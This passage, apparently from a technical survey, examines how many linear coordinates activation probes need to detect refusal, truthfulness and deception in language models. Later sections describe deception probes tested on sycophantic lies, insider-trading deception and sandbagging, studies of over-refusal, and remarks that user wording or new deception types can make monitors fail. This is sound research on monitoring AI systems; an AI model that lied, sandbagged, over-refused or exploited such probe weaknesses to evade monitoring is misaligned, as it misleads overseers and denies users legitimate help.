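The measurements are consistent with each other. In every row, the result in the last column comes from a single direction, and the first coordinate does worse because it is a different direction. Ordering the coordinates by variance worked worst for finding that direction, but the tasks and models also differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering.

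All of these results apply within a single dataset, which may contain only one or a few routes. Lee and colleagues found that the differences of means from separate datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.12. Cho and colleagues found a cosine of 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval datasets. The span dimension could therefore rise with almost every dataset added, even if each dataset needs only one coordinate.

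Training on several datasets together can sometimes find a single direction that works across datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA alone, its average AUROC on three other datasets was 0.660. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one left out, the average was 0.905. Both probes were linear, so the improvement came from a different direction, without an extra coordinate. The same change barely helped GPT-2, whose average AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.503. Either GPT-2 has no direction that works across these datasets, or this training method didn't find one.

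### Choosing where to stop

The stopping rule can change the coordinate count even when the order and the data stay the same. Applying three rules to the eleven curves published by Cho and colleagues gives the following results.

| Rule | Number of PLS components |
|---|---|
| Highest AUROC | 2 to 8 |
| Fewest components within 0.02 of the highest AUROC | 2 in ten models, 3 in one |
| Fewest components within 0.05 of the highest AUROC | 1 in nine models, 2 in two |

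The peak is the least stable of the three because the curves are nearly flat around it. In one model, the AUROC was 0.951 with two, three and four components, so a tiny change in the data could move the peak. Using a tolerance avoids this. The estimate then depends on how much error the researcher will accept, as it should under the definition of the separating dimension.

A fixed threshold has a similar effect on the Gemma 3 curves. A threshold of 0.90 gives three PCs at 4B and five in the other models. Raising it to 0.99 gives 20 at 1B, 10 at 4B, 50 at 12B and 5 at 27B. These counts also depend on which numbers of PCs the study tested. It tested three and then five, so four might have been enough where the result is five.

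Another rule is to stop adding coordinates when the next one brings no statistically significant improvement. Under this rule, the count tends to grow with the size of the test set. With 100 test cases, chance could easily explain a gain of 0.01 in AUROC, but with 100,000 cases even a much smaller gain would be significant, so the researcher would keep adding coordinates of no practical value.

Whatever rule is used to choose *k*, the final score tends to be too high if it comes from the same data as that choice. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing *k* within each training set and scoring the chosen probe on cases outside that set. Cho and colleagues checked their choices of layer and dimension this way. They estimated a bias of 0.005 in Qwen2-7B and −0.026 in GPT-2 Large, which is small compared with the differences between models but about as large as the gains from using five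 components instead of two.

The best *k* also depends on the number of labelled examples. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a probe on three PLS components was more accurate than one on the full activation with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but less accurate with 500 or more. The model and its activations were the same in both cases, so three coordinates can give better accuracy on a small sample simply because there are too few examples to estimate thousands of weights reliably.

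### Incorrect labels can move the peak

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, show how far the peak can move while the activations stay fixed. They studied image-recognition networks, not language models. For each network, they took activations for 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten object classes, and replaced some labels with wrong ones. They computed the PCs without using the labels, fitted a probe at each number of PCs and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

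The results below are for ResNet-18, whose activations have 512 entries.

| Share of wrong training labels | Best number of PCs | Accuracy at the best number | Accuracy with all 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 20% | About 60 | 79.0% | 73.6% |
| 40% | About 40 | 76.7% | 64.0% |

The images and the network were the same in every row. A probe with all 512 PCs has enough weights to fit many of the wrong labels, and removing the later PCs reduces that capacity. In another network, EfficientNet-B0, the full probe's accuracy with 40% wrong labels was 49.0%, compared with 85.0% at the best number of PCs.

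A linear classifier never needs more than nine directions to separate ten classes, so none of these peaks is the number it needs. Wang and Zhang also found that, in ResNet-18, the first 11 PCs contained 90% of the separation between the class means and the first 40 contained 98.9%. With correct labels, the best result still came from using all 512 PCs.

Part of the benefit comes from having fewer coordinates of any kind. Wang and Zhang replaced the PCs with the same number of random directions and still got roughly 40% to 75% of the improvement. The rest came from keeping the leading PCs, which happened to contain most of the class signal. In a language model whose useful direction has low variance, discarding the later PCs could reduce accuracy more than it improves it.

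A stronger penalty on large weights worked better than dropping coordinates. Wang and Zhang used 1,000 held-out, correctly labelled images to choose the strength of the penalty, the number of PCs, or both. In all six comparisons, the probe with every coordinate and a tuned penalty was more accurate than the best alternative with fewer PCs, by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. For ResNet-18 with 40% wrong labels, it reached 78.6% compared with 75.9%. A sweep that uses the same weak penalty at every *k* can therefore produce a peak in accuracy that disappears with better tuning.

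The labelling errors in this experiment were random, but errors in behaviour labels seldom are. For example, a search for stock phrases will miss the same unusual wording of a refusal every time, and a probe might learn that error as if it were part of the outcome. Such errors could move the peak in either direction.

### Sweeps with many outcomes

A rank sweep can give an informative linear count when there are many outcomes to predict. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. For each of the 64 squares, a linear probe uses the model's 512-entry activations to predict whether the square is empty, holds the current player's piece, or holds an opponent's piece. The probes use 192 weight vectors, three per square,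 and are right 99% of the time.

An SVD of a matrix containing all 192 vectors was used to see how many directions the probes use. Accuracy was 85% when only the leading 80 directions were kept and 99% with the leading 120.

The second figure is close to the theoretical maximum, which suggests that the squares share hardly any directions. Separating three outcomes takes at most two directions, and 60 of the 64 squares have three outcomes. The four central squares are never empty, because the game starts with pieces on them, so each has two outcomes and needs at most one direction. The maximum is therefore 60 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 124.

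A probe trained with a limit on its size gives a lower count. The probe describes each square with 52 numbers and each state of a square with two, and it computes every prediction from 52 × 2 = 104 linear coordinates of the activation. Its accuracy was also about 99%, so 104 coordinates are enough, 16 fewer than the SVD needed to reach that level.

The two counts differ because an SVD preserves the original weights as closely as possible, including some that matter little to the predictions. Training the probe with only 104 coordinates instead selects directions for their accuracy. A different design might need fewer than 104.

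## What intrinsic-dimension estimators measure

Intrinsic-dimension estimators estimate the number of independent ways in which activations vary. Unlike a rank sweep, which needs an outcome label for every activation, they need only the activations, so a researcher can run them on any layer without first deciding what counts as a refusal. The number they estimate can be far higher or far lower than the number of coordinates needed to separate the outcomes.

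### Estimates from variances

One common estimate is the number of leading principal components whose variances, or eigenvalues, add up to a set share of the total, such as 80%. The participation ratio avoids choosing a share. With eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If 50 components have equal variances and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 50. Unequal variances lower it, because squaring gives the largest ones more weight. For example, variances of 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 104² / 10,004, or about 1.08. The first component has 96% of the variance, so an 80% threshold also needs only one component.

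Suppose the outcomes differ only along one of the four minor axes. Refusals average 0.95 on that axis and compliances average −0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.31 within each outcome, so the axis has a total variance of 1. A threshold at 0 then classifies 99.9% of cases correctly. A researcher who kept only the first component because the participation ratio was close to 1 would discard this axis.

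### Estimates from distances

Nearest-neighbour estimators rely on points accumulating faster with distance in higher dimensions. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of other points within that distance, whereas in ten dimensions it multiplies the number by 1,024.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN, which uses the distances from each activation to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, and its second nearest, *r*₂. If the activations have *m* dimensions and are spread evenly over this small neighbourhood, the chance that *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*m*), a result restated in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). For example, the ratio exceeds 2 for half the points on a line, but for only about one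 point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

The natural logarithm of the ratio averages 1/*m*, so the maximum-likelihood estimate from *n* activations is

*n* / Σ log(*r*₂/*r*₁).

Three activations with ratios of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0 would give an estimate of 3/1.19, or about 2.5. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) describes a variant that plots the cumulative distribution of the ratios on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line through the origin and uses the line's slope as the estimate.

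An older estimator uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived it by treating the nearby points as a Poisson process, in which points fall independently at a constant rate. If *T*ⱼ is the distance from an activation to its *j*th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that activation is

(*k* − 1) / Σ log(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ), summing over *j* from 1 to *k* − 1.

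Cho and colleagues applied this method to their correctness data and averaged the estimates over activations and over values of *k* from 5 to 20. Averaging estimates works badly with very few neighbours. With *k* = 2, two activations with log ratios of 0.1 and 0.9 have estimates of 10 and 1.1, which average about 5.6. TwoNN averages the log ratios before inverting them, which gives 2.

Nearest-neighbour estimators also give different results from PCA on curved shapes. Activations spaced evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number, the angle, gives the position on the circle. The angle is not a linear coordinate, so the intrinsic dimension doesn't limit how many linear coordinates a probe might need.

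### Routes that look like lines

No outcome label appears in any of these formulas. An artificial case with several routes shows how much this matters.

Suppose a model has ten routes, and the activations on each route lie along their own axis, between 5 and 15. On every route, the model complies below 10 and refuses above it. If 100 activations are scattered evenly along each segment, almost every activation has its two nearest neighbours on the same segment. TwoNN therefore gives a dimension of about 1, and would give the same result for two routes or 200.

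The segments together span ten dimensions, and their participation ratio is 9.1. The span dimension is also ten, because the difference between refusal and compliance lies along a different axis on each route. Yet a single linear probe separates the outcomes perfectly by adding the ten entries and comparing the total with 10.

The table compares this cloud with two others, assuming unlimited data. In the first two clouds, the outcomes differ along one axis of variance 1, as described above.

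| Cloud | Components for 80% of variance | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Coordinates a linear probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 5 | 1 |
| Fifty variances of 1 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Ten line-like routes | 8 | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the labels can have the opposite effect. Suppose the model refuses below 10 and complies above it on five of the ten routes. The activations are unchanged, so every estimate stays the same, but no linear probe can separate the outcomes any more. The probe's score would have to rise through the threshold on five routes and fall through it on the others, which would require the threshold to be both positive and negative.

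Rare routes have little influence on either kind of estimate. Suppose there are four routes, each with its activations clustered tightly around a point on its own axis, and all four points are equally far from the origin. If the routes are equally common, the participation ratio is about 3. With the earlier shares of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, it falls to 1.8, and leaving out the rarest route lowers it only to 1.6.

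TwoNN is even less sensitive. If a route has only one activation in the sample, that activation's two nearest neighbours lie on other routes at similar distances, so the log of the ratio of those distances is close to 0. Ten such activations among 1,000 would raise an estimate of 1 to about 1.01.

### Sample size, noise and scale

The nearest-neighbour formulas assume that neighbours are close enough for the density to be nearly constant between them. Spacing points a tenth of the data's range apart takes about ten points on a line, but about 10²⁰ in twenty dimensions. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* shows that TwoNN's estimate approaches the true dimension as the sample grows, and tests it on curved and uneven datasets of up to 20 dimensions. With samples of practical size, the estimate is usually too low for clouds with many more than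 20 dimensions.

Small samples also limit estimates based on variances. PCA subtracts the mean, so 48 activations can have at most 47 components with any variance. Even if the activations came from a distribution with equal variance in every direction of a 4,000-dimensional space, their participation ratio would be only about 47.

Noise tends to raise nearest-neighbour estimates. Suppose neighbouring activations on a line-like route are 0.1 apart, and each of their 4,000 entries has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise alone would put two copies of the same activation about 0.9 apart. Distances between neighbours would then mostly reflect noise, and TwoNN would estimate a dimension far above 1.

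Looking at more distant neighbours can help, because the line is still visible at distances much larger than the noise. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to ratios of distances to any two neighbours. The resulting estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise and can be used to track how the estimate changes with distance. A researcher has some reason to trust an estimate that stays about the same over a wide range of distances. If the estimate keeps changing, a single published figure depends on the distance chosen.

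Studies of behaviour switches often use paired prompts, such as the same question with a correct and an incorrect answer, and this can bias TwoNN in the other direction. If each activation is half as far from its pair as from its next neighbour, every ratio is 2 and TwoNN gives 1/log 2, or about 1.4, whatever the true dimension. Estimates that also use later neighbours are less affected, because only one of their distances involves the pair.

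### The variance of over-refusals

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used a variance threshold to compare two kinds of refusal in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In a harmful refusal, the model declines a dangerous request. In an over-refusal, it declines a legitimate task, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas, because the text is sensitive.

Maskey and colleagues ran PCA on each kind of refusal separately and counted the components needed to reach 80% of the variance. Over-refusals needed substantially more components, and the gap persisted through the middle layers. They conclude that over-refusal spans a higher-dimensional subspace and that a small set of directions may not be enough to capture its signal.

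The sample sizes probably don't explain the gap. The published totals are 48 over-refusals and 75 harmful refusals, although the task counts for harmful refusals add up to 104. With either figure, the over-refusals had the smaller sample, which on its own would tend to lower their dimension count.

The components describe how refusals differ from one another, and the calculation doesn't use compliant responses. Much of that variation may come from the task or the subject of the text. The harmful refusals came from five tasks and the over-refusals from only two. Maskey and colleagues found that the task was the dominant structure in the middle layers, so the mix of tasks could strongly affect the count.

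More variation between tasks can reduce the number of components needed. Suppose a set of refusals has 40 components with a variance of 1 each, so 32 are needed to reach 80% of the total variance. Mixing in tasks that differ strongly along one of these axes might add 60 to that axis's variance. The total is then 100, and the first component accounts for 61, so only 20 components are needed. Harmful refusals did have more of their variance in the leading component, as this explanation would predict. Comparing the two kinds of refusal within a single task would test the explanation.

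Maskey and colleagues' second analysis does use compliant responses. For each task, they took the difference in mean activation between refusals and compliant responses, then measured how much of the resulting set of directions a single direction could capture. This measure is closer to the span dimension.

| Share captured by one direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
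| Harmful refusal | 79.7% | 78.9% | 73.5% |
| Over-refusal | 46.9% | 74.6% | 67.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 32.8 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

The difference is large only in Llama, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from the other two models is weaker. Some of the difference could also be noise. Their extended Llama dataset contains 155 over-refusals for identifying keywords but only one for shuffling words, and a direction estimated from so few cases could be very inaccurate.

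Even if the directions differ between tasks, a single linear probe might be enough, as with the ten line-like routes. Maskey and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell over-refusals from harmful refusals. The probes reached perfect accuracy from the early layers, but the researchers note that the probes may have detected differences in the source texts.

### Low-dimensional descriptions of reasoning

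Several studies report that language-model activations occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 for models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 entries. Cho and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions of 8 to 12 at the layers where their correctness probes worked best.

Such figures don't mean that a few linear coordinates contain all the information. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence as eight models reasoned through problems. Across about 9,800 chains of reasoning, with about 40,000 steps between sentences, 40 principal components accounted for roughly half the variance.

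The other half lay outside those components, and a difference between correct and incorrect reasoning could be there too. Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 partly to keep the calculations manageable, and they don't claim that reasoning is confined to that subspace. They aimed to predict the next activation, and a model that switched between four modes of reasoning explained about 68% of its variation, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. The four modes are clusters of steps, so their number isn't a count of coordinates either.

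The best low-dimensional description also depends on its purpose. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) replaced PCA with an embedding trained to place neighbouring sentences from the same chain of reasoning close together. They report that it gave a better balance between predicting the next step and recovering distinct modes. PCA keeps what varies most and this embedding keeps what changes coherently from one sentence to the next, but neither selects coordinates to separate outcomes.

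### Comparing intrinsic dimension between outcomes

Intrinsic dimension could still help predict the outcome if activations were locally more complex under one outcome than the other. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), Yin, Srinivasa and Chang proposed this for truthfulness.

Cho and colleagues tested the idea again on nine models. They calculated the Levina–Bickel estimate at each answer's activation from its 20 nearest neighbours, and used it to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance, even though they used the full dataset to choose whether a high or low dimension should indicate a correct answer. Comparing each activation with the two class means, after a projection fitted with labels, gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.94, so the activations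 contained information about correctness that was mostly absent from their local dimension.

The same study compared intrinsic dimension across layers. Layers with a lower dimension tended to have better probes, but dimension explained only 18% of the variation in AUROC. Both quantities change with depth, so this link may not be causal. In GPT-2, the intrinsic dimension fell from 14.2 halfway through the network to 11.5 three-quarters of the way through, and the AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.670. In Mistral-7B, the dimension rose from 25 at layer 25 to over 80 in the last few layers. The best probe was at layer 23, before this rise, so the extra dimensions didn't make the outcomes easier to separate.

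Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, had much more success by treating each prompt as its own cloud, with one point per token. They used Gride to estimate each cloud's dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B, then applied logistic regression to these estimates to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. They took subsets of 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts from three datasets of prompts between 500 and 1,000 tokens long.

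| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension at each layer | Entropy at each layer | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The figures are accuracies. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are. Llama Guard 3 is a language model trained to flag unsafe prompts.

These labels describe the prompt, not whether the model complied, so the result concerns a possible cause of refusal more than refusal itself. The classifier may also have detected how predictable the text was. Viswanathan and colleagues found that prompts with a higher intrinsic dimension were harder for the model to predict, and that shuffling a prompt's tokens raised its dimension. In the Attack dataset, the benign texts came from the Pile, a general text collection, so the two classes differed in source as well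 as intent. However, the classifier transferred between datasets, which suggests it didn't rely only on features of one source.

Accuracy was lower for short prompts. At 100 to 200 tokens, it was 0.79 on the Malicious dataset and 0.60 on Jailbreak, but still 0.89 on Attack. Viswanathan and colleagues recommend about 500 tokens for a reliable estimate, and many requests are far shorter than that.

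The estimate also depends on which points make up the cloud. The tokens of one prompt typically have an intrinsic dimension of around 10, whereas the last tokens of many different prompts have one of around 40. Shuffling the text raises the first figure but lowers the second, according to earlier work that Viswanathan and colleagues cite. A claim that refusals have a higher intrinsic dimension than compliances therefore means little unless it specifies what each point represents.

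*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses "intrinsic dimensionality" to mean the number of parameters a model needs to fit a task, rather than a property of its activations. Replacing half the training examples with reasoning that led to wrong answers raised this number more than 500-fold for one style of reasoning and about 125-fold for another. These increases show that inconsistent examples are harder to fit, but they don't indicate how many coordinates separate correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

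An intrinsic-dimension estimate is useful for describing the activations and deciding when to run a check with labels. Suppose adding fiction prompts to a refusal dataset raises its participation ratio from 3 to 6. The new activations vary in ways the old ones did not, perhaps because the model has another mechanism for refusal or only because fiction covers different subjects. A researcher could test the probe fitted to the old prompts on fiction prompts that the model refused and others that it accepted. If the probe ranks the refused prompts above the accepted ones, the old coordinates still separate the outcomes, despite the higher participation ratio.

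## Probes tested on routes they were not trained on

Testing an old refusal probe on fiction prompts would show whether it works on a route missing from its training data. Researchers have studied this problem most closely with true and false statements, where the missing route is negation.

### Affirmative and negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that a truth classifier trained on affirmative statements failed when "not" was added to those statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) investigated why. They used statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, along with a negated version of each statement, and recorded activations at the last token of each one in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B.

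They modelled the difference between true and false statements with two vectors. The general vector, *G*, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent vector, *P*, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. The differences in mean activation are then

affirmative: true − false = 2(*G* + *P*)

negated: true − false = 2(*G* − *P*).

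A probe trained only on affirmative statements has a direction of roughly *G* + *P*. If the two vectors are at right angles, the gap between true and false negated statements along that direction is proportional to the squared length of *G* minus the squared length of *P*. The probe therefore works on negated statements if *G* is longer, ranks false ones above true ones if *P* is longer, and can't separate true from false if the lengths are equal.

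Adding negated statements raises the span dimension from one to two, because *G* + *P* and *G* − *P* point in different directions. But *G* alone separates true from false for both kinds of statement, with an AUROC of 0.98. A researcher who had only affirmative statements would have reported one coordinate, which is the right number for ranking these statements, but would have identified *G* + *P* instead of *G*.

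Negation also shifts the activations of true and false statements together, so a fixed threshold needs a small correction. To make it, Bürger and colleagues added a second coordinate for whether the statement is negated and fit a logistic regression to both. The regression combines the two coordinates into a single direction, so one linear coordinate is still enough to separate true statements from false ones.

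They also tested several classifiers on a topic left out of training. Their own classifier was right 93.9% of the time and ordinary logistic regression 94.6%. But on 104 clear lies and truthful replies from role-play scenarios, their classifier scored 93.8% and logistic regression only 79%. Each classifier uses one direction, so the difference came from the choice of direction. The test on the left-out topic had not shown this difference, perhaps because statements about a new topic still resembled the training data.

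### Layers and models

The balance between the two directions changes across the model's layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

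These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of *P* and *G*, so the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will reverse on negated statements in early layers and work on them in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, although it was nearly perfect on affirmative ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well.

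The shares also imply that the differences for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. As *P* shrinks in later layers, the two differences become nearly parallel, so an estimate of their span's dimension that allows for any noise would fall from two to one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. The count of two therefore describes how the model represents truth at layer 12 and can't be assumed to apply to the whole model.

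Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight Llama models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
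| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic could pass with a probe barely better than guessing. They also used one layer per model, layer 12 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong at that depth in the instruct version, so the two topics may have failed as much because of the layer as because of the model.

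### Other statements and tasks

The shared direction also works well on slightly more complex sentences. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, a direction fitted to affirmative and negated statements separated true from false when two statements were joined by "and" or "or". Bao and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B, with weaker results for "or" on three topics. The joined statements reused facts from the training data, so the tests covered only new sentence forms.

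Probes transfer poorly when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements about how many of the listed cities are in a given country. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUROC of 0.82 on lists of that length, so the model's activations contained a linear signal. A probe trained on lists of two detected little of it, with an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five.

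Some of the arithmetic results have a different explanation. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But under one of the prompts, even a probe trained on sums with three operations scored only 0.59 on sums of the same kind. There was little linear signal at that layer and token position, so reading more linear coordinates there would probably not help.

The instruction before a statement also affects probes. When Poulis and colleagues put a question about whether the statement was correct before it, the probe directions for simple factual statements became almost perpendicular to those fitted without the question. At some layers, probes fitted without the question also did much worse on activations recorded with it. A user's wording could make a monitor fail even on familiar facts and topics.

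### A shared direction for truth and lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer across more varied kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five of its datasets contain true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. A sixth contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In a seventh, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectations and counts as a lie.

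Probes trained on any of the first five datasets worked well on the other four but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the last two. A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best separate probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain usually fails to find it.

This repeats the pattern seen with negation on a larger scale, and is good evidence that one coordinate can cover many routes. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe only on domains included in its training data, so the result doesn't show that the general direction would work on a new route. They warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

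A probe trained on the seventh dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them in reverse. This is partly expected, because true statements in that dataset are labelled as lies. A researcher interested in literal truth would reverse those labels, and might then need a different direction to cover the cases.

Ying and colleagues predicted how well probes would transfer between domains by comparing the weights of each pair of domains' probes. They used a cosine that accounts for how much the test activations vary along each direction. This adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

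The adjusted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test activations. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 5) and another (1, −5), and the two entries of the activation vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995 because the second entry barely changes. Counting these as two directions would include a difference that has almost no effect on how the probes rank the activations. The adjusted cosine can't predict transfer to an unlabelled route, though, because it needs a probe trained on that route.

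Training a base model to behave as an assistant can also change how well probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the statement types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Researchers may therefore need to recheck which routes a set of training data covers for each version of a model.

A new kind of case may have a new outcome. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) added statements about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country, which the model has no basis for calling true or false. Across 16 models, it found a third signal distinct from truth and falsehood. Separating three outcomes can take two linear directions, so needing a second coordinate here wouldn't mean that the model reaches "true" by two routes.

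### A deception probe trained on role-play

The studies of truth do not show how a probe could find a shared direction without examples from every route. Yoo and Skapars (2026) approached this question in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by changing which coordinates the probe could use. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other settings: Insider Trading Report, Insider Trading Confirm and Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

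Yoo and Skapars took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged them over the tokens of each response. GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and they removed the ambiguous ones. The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on Insider Trading Report, 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

To find out whether the activations contained a better direction, they computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. They then trained a probe on these components for each of the three settings, using that setting's labels. The AUROCs rose to 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the space spanned by these components contained better directions than the one the role-play probe used.

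Yoo and Skapars then kept the role-play training labels but ran a greedy search for a better subset of the 100 PCs. At each step, they tried adding each remaining PC in turn, refitted the probe to the role-play data, and kept the PC that gave the highest AUROC on labelled examples from the target setting. They stopped when no PC improved the AUROC by more than 0.001.

The final score comes from target examples that the search had not used. The search kept an average of 8 PCs for the Insider Trading Confirm target, 14 for Sandbagging and 15 for Insider Trading Report. The table shows the two settings where the original probe was weak.

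| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play labels, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play labels, 19 PCs chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play labels, PCs chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target labels, 100 PCs | 0.936 | 0.869 |

In both settings, keeping the same number of highest-variance PCs worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from having fewer weights to fit.

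Removing a coordinate can help a probe work in a new setting. Suppose deception in role-play moves the activation by (2, 2), where the first entry reflects deception in general and the second a theatrical style. With equal noise in both entries, the probe gives them equal weight. If deception in another setting moves the activation by (2, −2), the two entries cancel and the probe can't separate the outcomes. Without the second entry, the probe's direction is (1, 0), and it separates the outcomes in both settings.

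Yoo and Skapars describe the greedy result as an upper bound on transfer because the search uses labels from the target setting. A monitor facing an unfamiliar kind of deception has no such labels. Scoring on separate target examples prevents the search from merely fitting quirks of the sample, but those examples come from the same setting as the ones used to choose the PCs. The scores of 0.929 and 0.832 therefore show roughly what a very well-informed choice of PCs could achieve. The bound isn't strict, because a greedy search can miss the best combination.

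The probe is linear, so a single coordinate would give the same AUROC, and 8 to 15 PCs is therefore not the minimum number of coordinates needed. The number of PCs depends on the stopping rule, on how PCA happens to divide the space, and on the role-play weights, since the search can keep or drop a PC but can't adjust its weight to suit the target better.

Yoo and Skapars also ran a separate search for each setting, and only five PCs appeared in more than one selection. This doesn't establish whether one direction could work for all the settings. Training a single linear probe on role-play and the three targets together would test that directly, as it did for the kinds of truth that Ying and colleagues studied.

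Finding the right PCs without target labels was harder. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe brought no real improvement. For each PC, Yoo and Skapars then gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. The 19 PCs given the top rating in both runs closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging.

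This is a fairer test of a missing route because the selection used no target data. But it covers only one model and one source of training data, and the small gain on Sandbagging suggests that a plausible description of a PC is a weak guide to an unfamiliar kind of deception.

### Switching between many categories

The animal-naming task that Leckie and colleagues gave to language models allows many routes. A model can move from farm animals to sea animals, pets or reptiles, and each move counts as a switch. If every destination needed its own coordinate, a probe trained on some categories should fail on the others.

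Leckie and colleagues reduced the activations to 30 principal components and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model would switch at the next animal. They divided the data so that no category appeared in both the training and test sets. In Gemma-2-9B, the best AUROC was 0.72 just before the next animal and 0.87 at that animal. One linear coordinate therefore predicted switches moderately well for categories absent from training.

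Chance, rather than missing coordinates, may explain some or all of the gap between an AUROC of 0.72 and a perfect score of 1. The models chose each token partly at random, so the same activation could lead to a switch on one run and not on the next. Even the exact committor, the true probability of a switch, would therefore have an AUROC below 1. Sampling many continuations from the same point in a list would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

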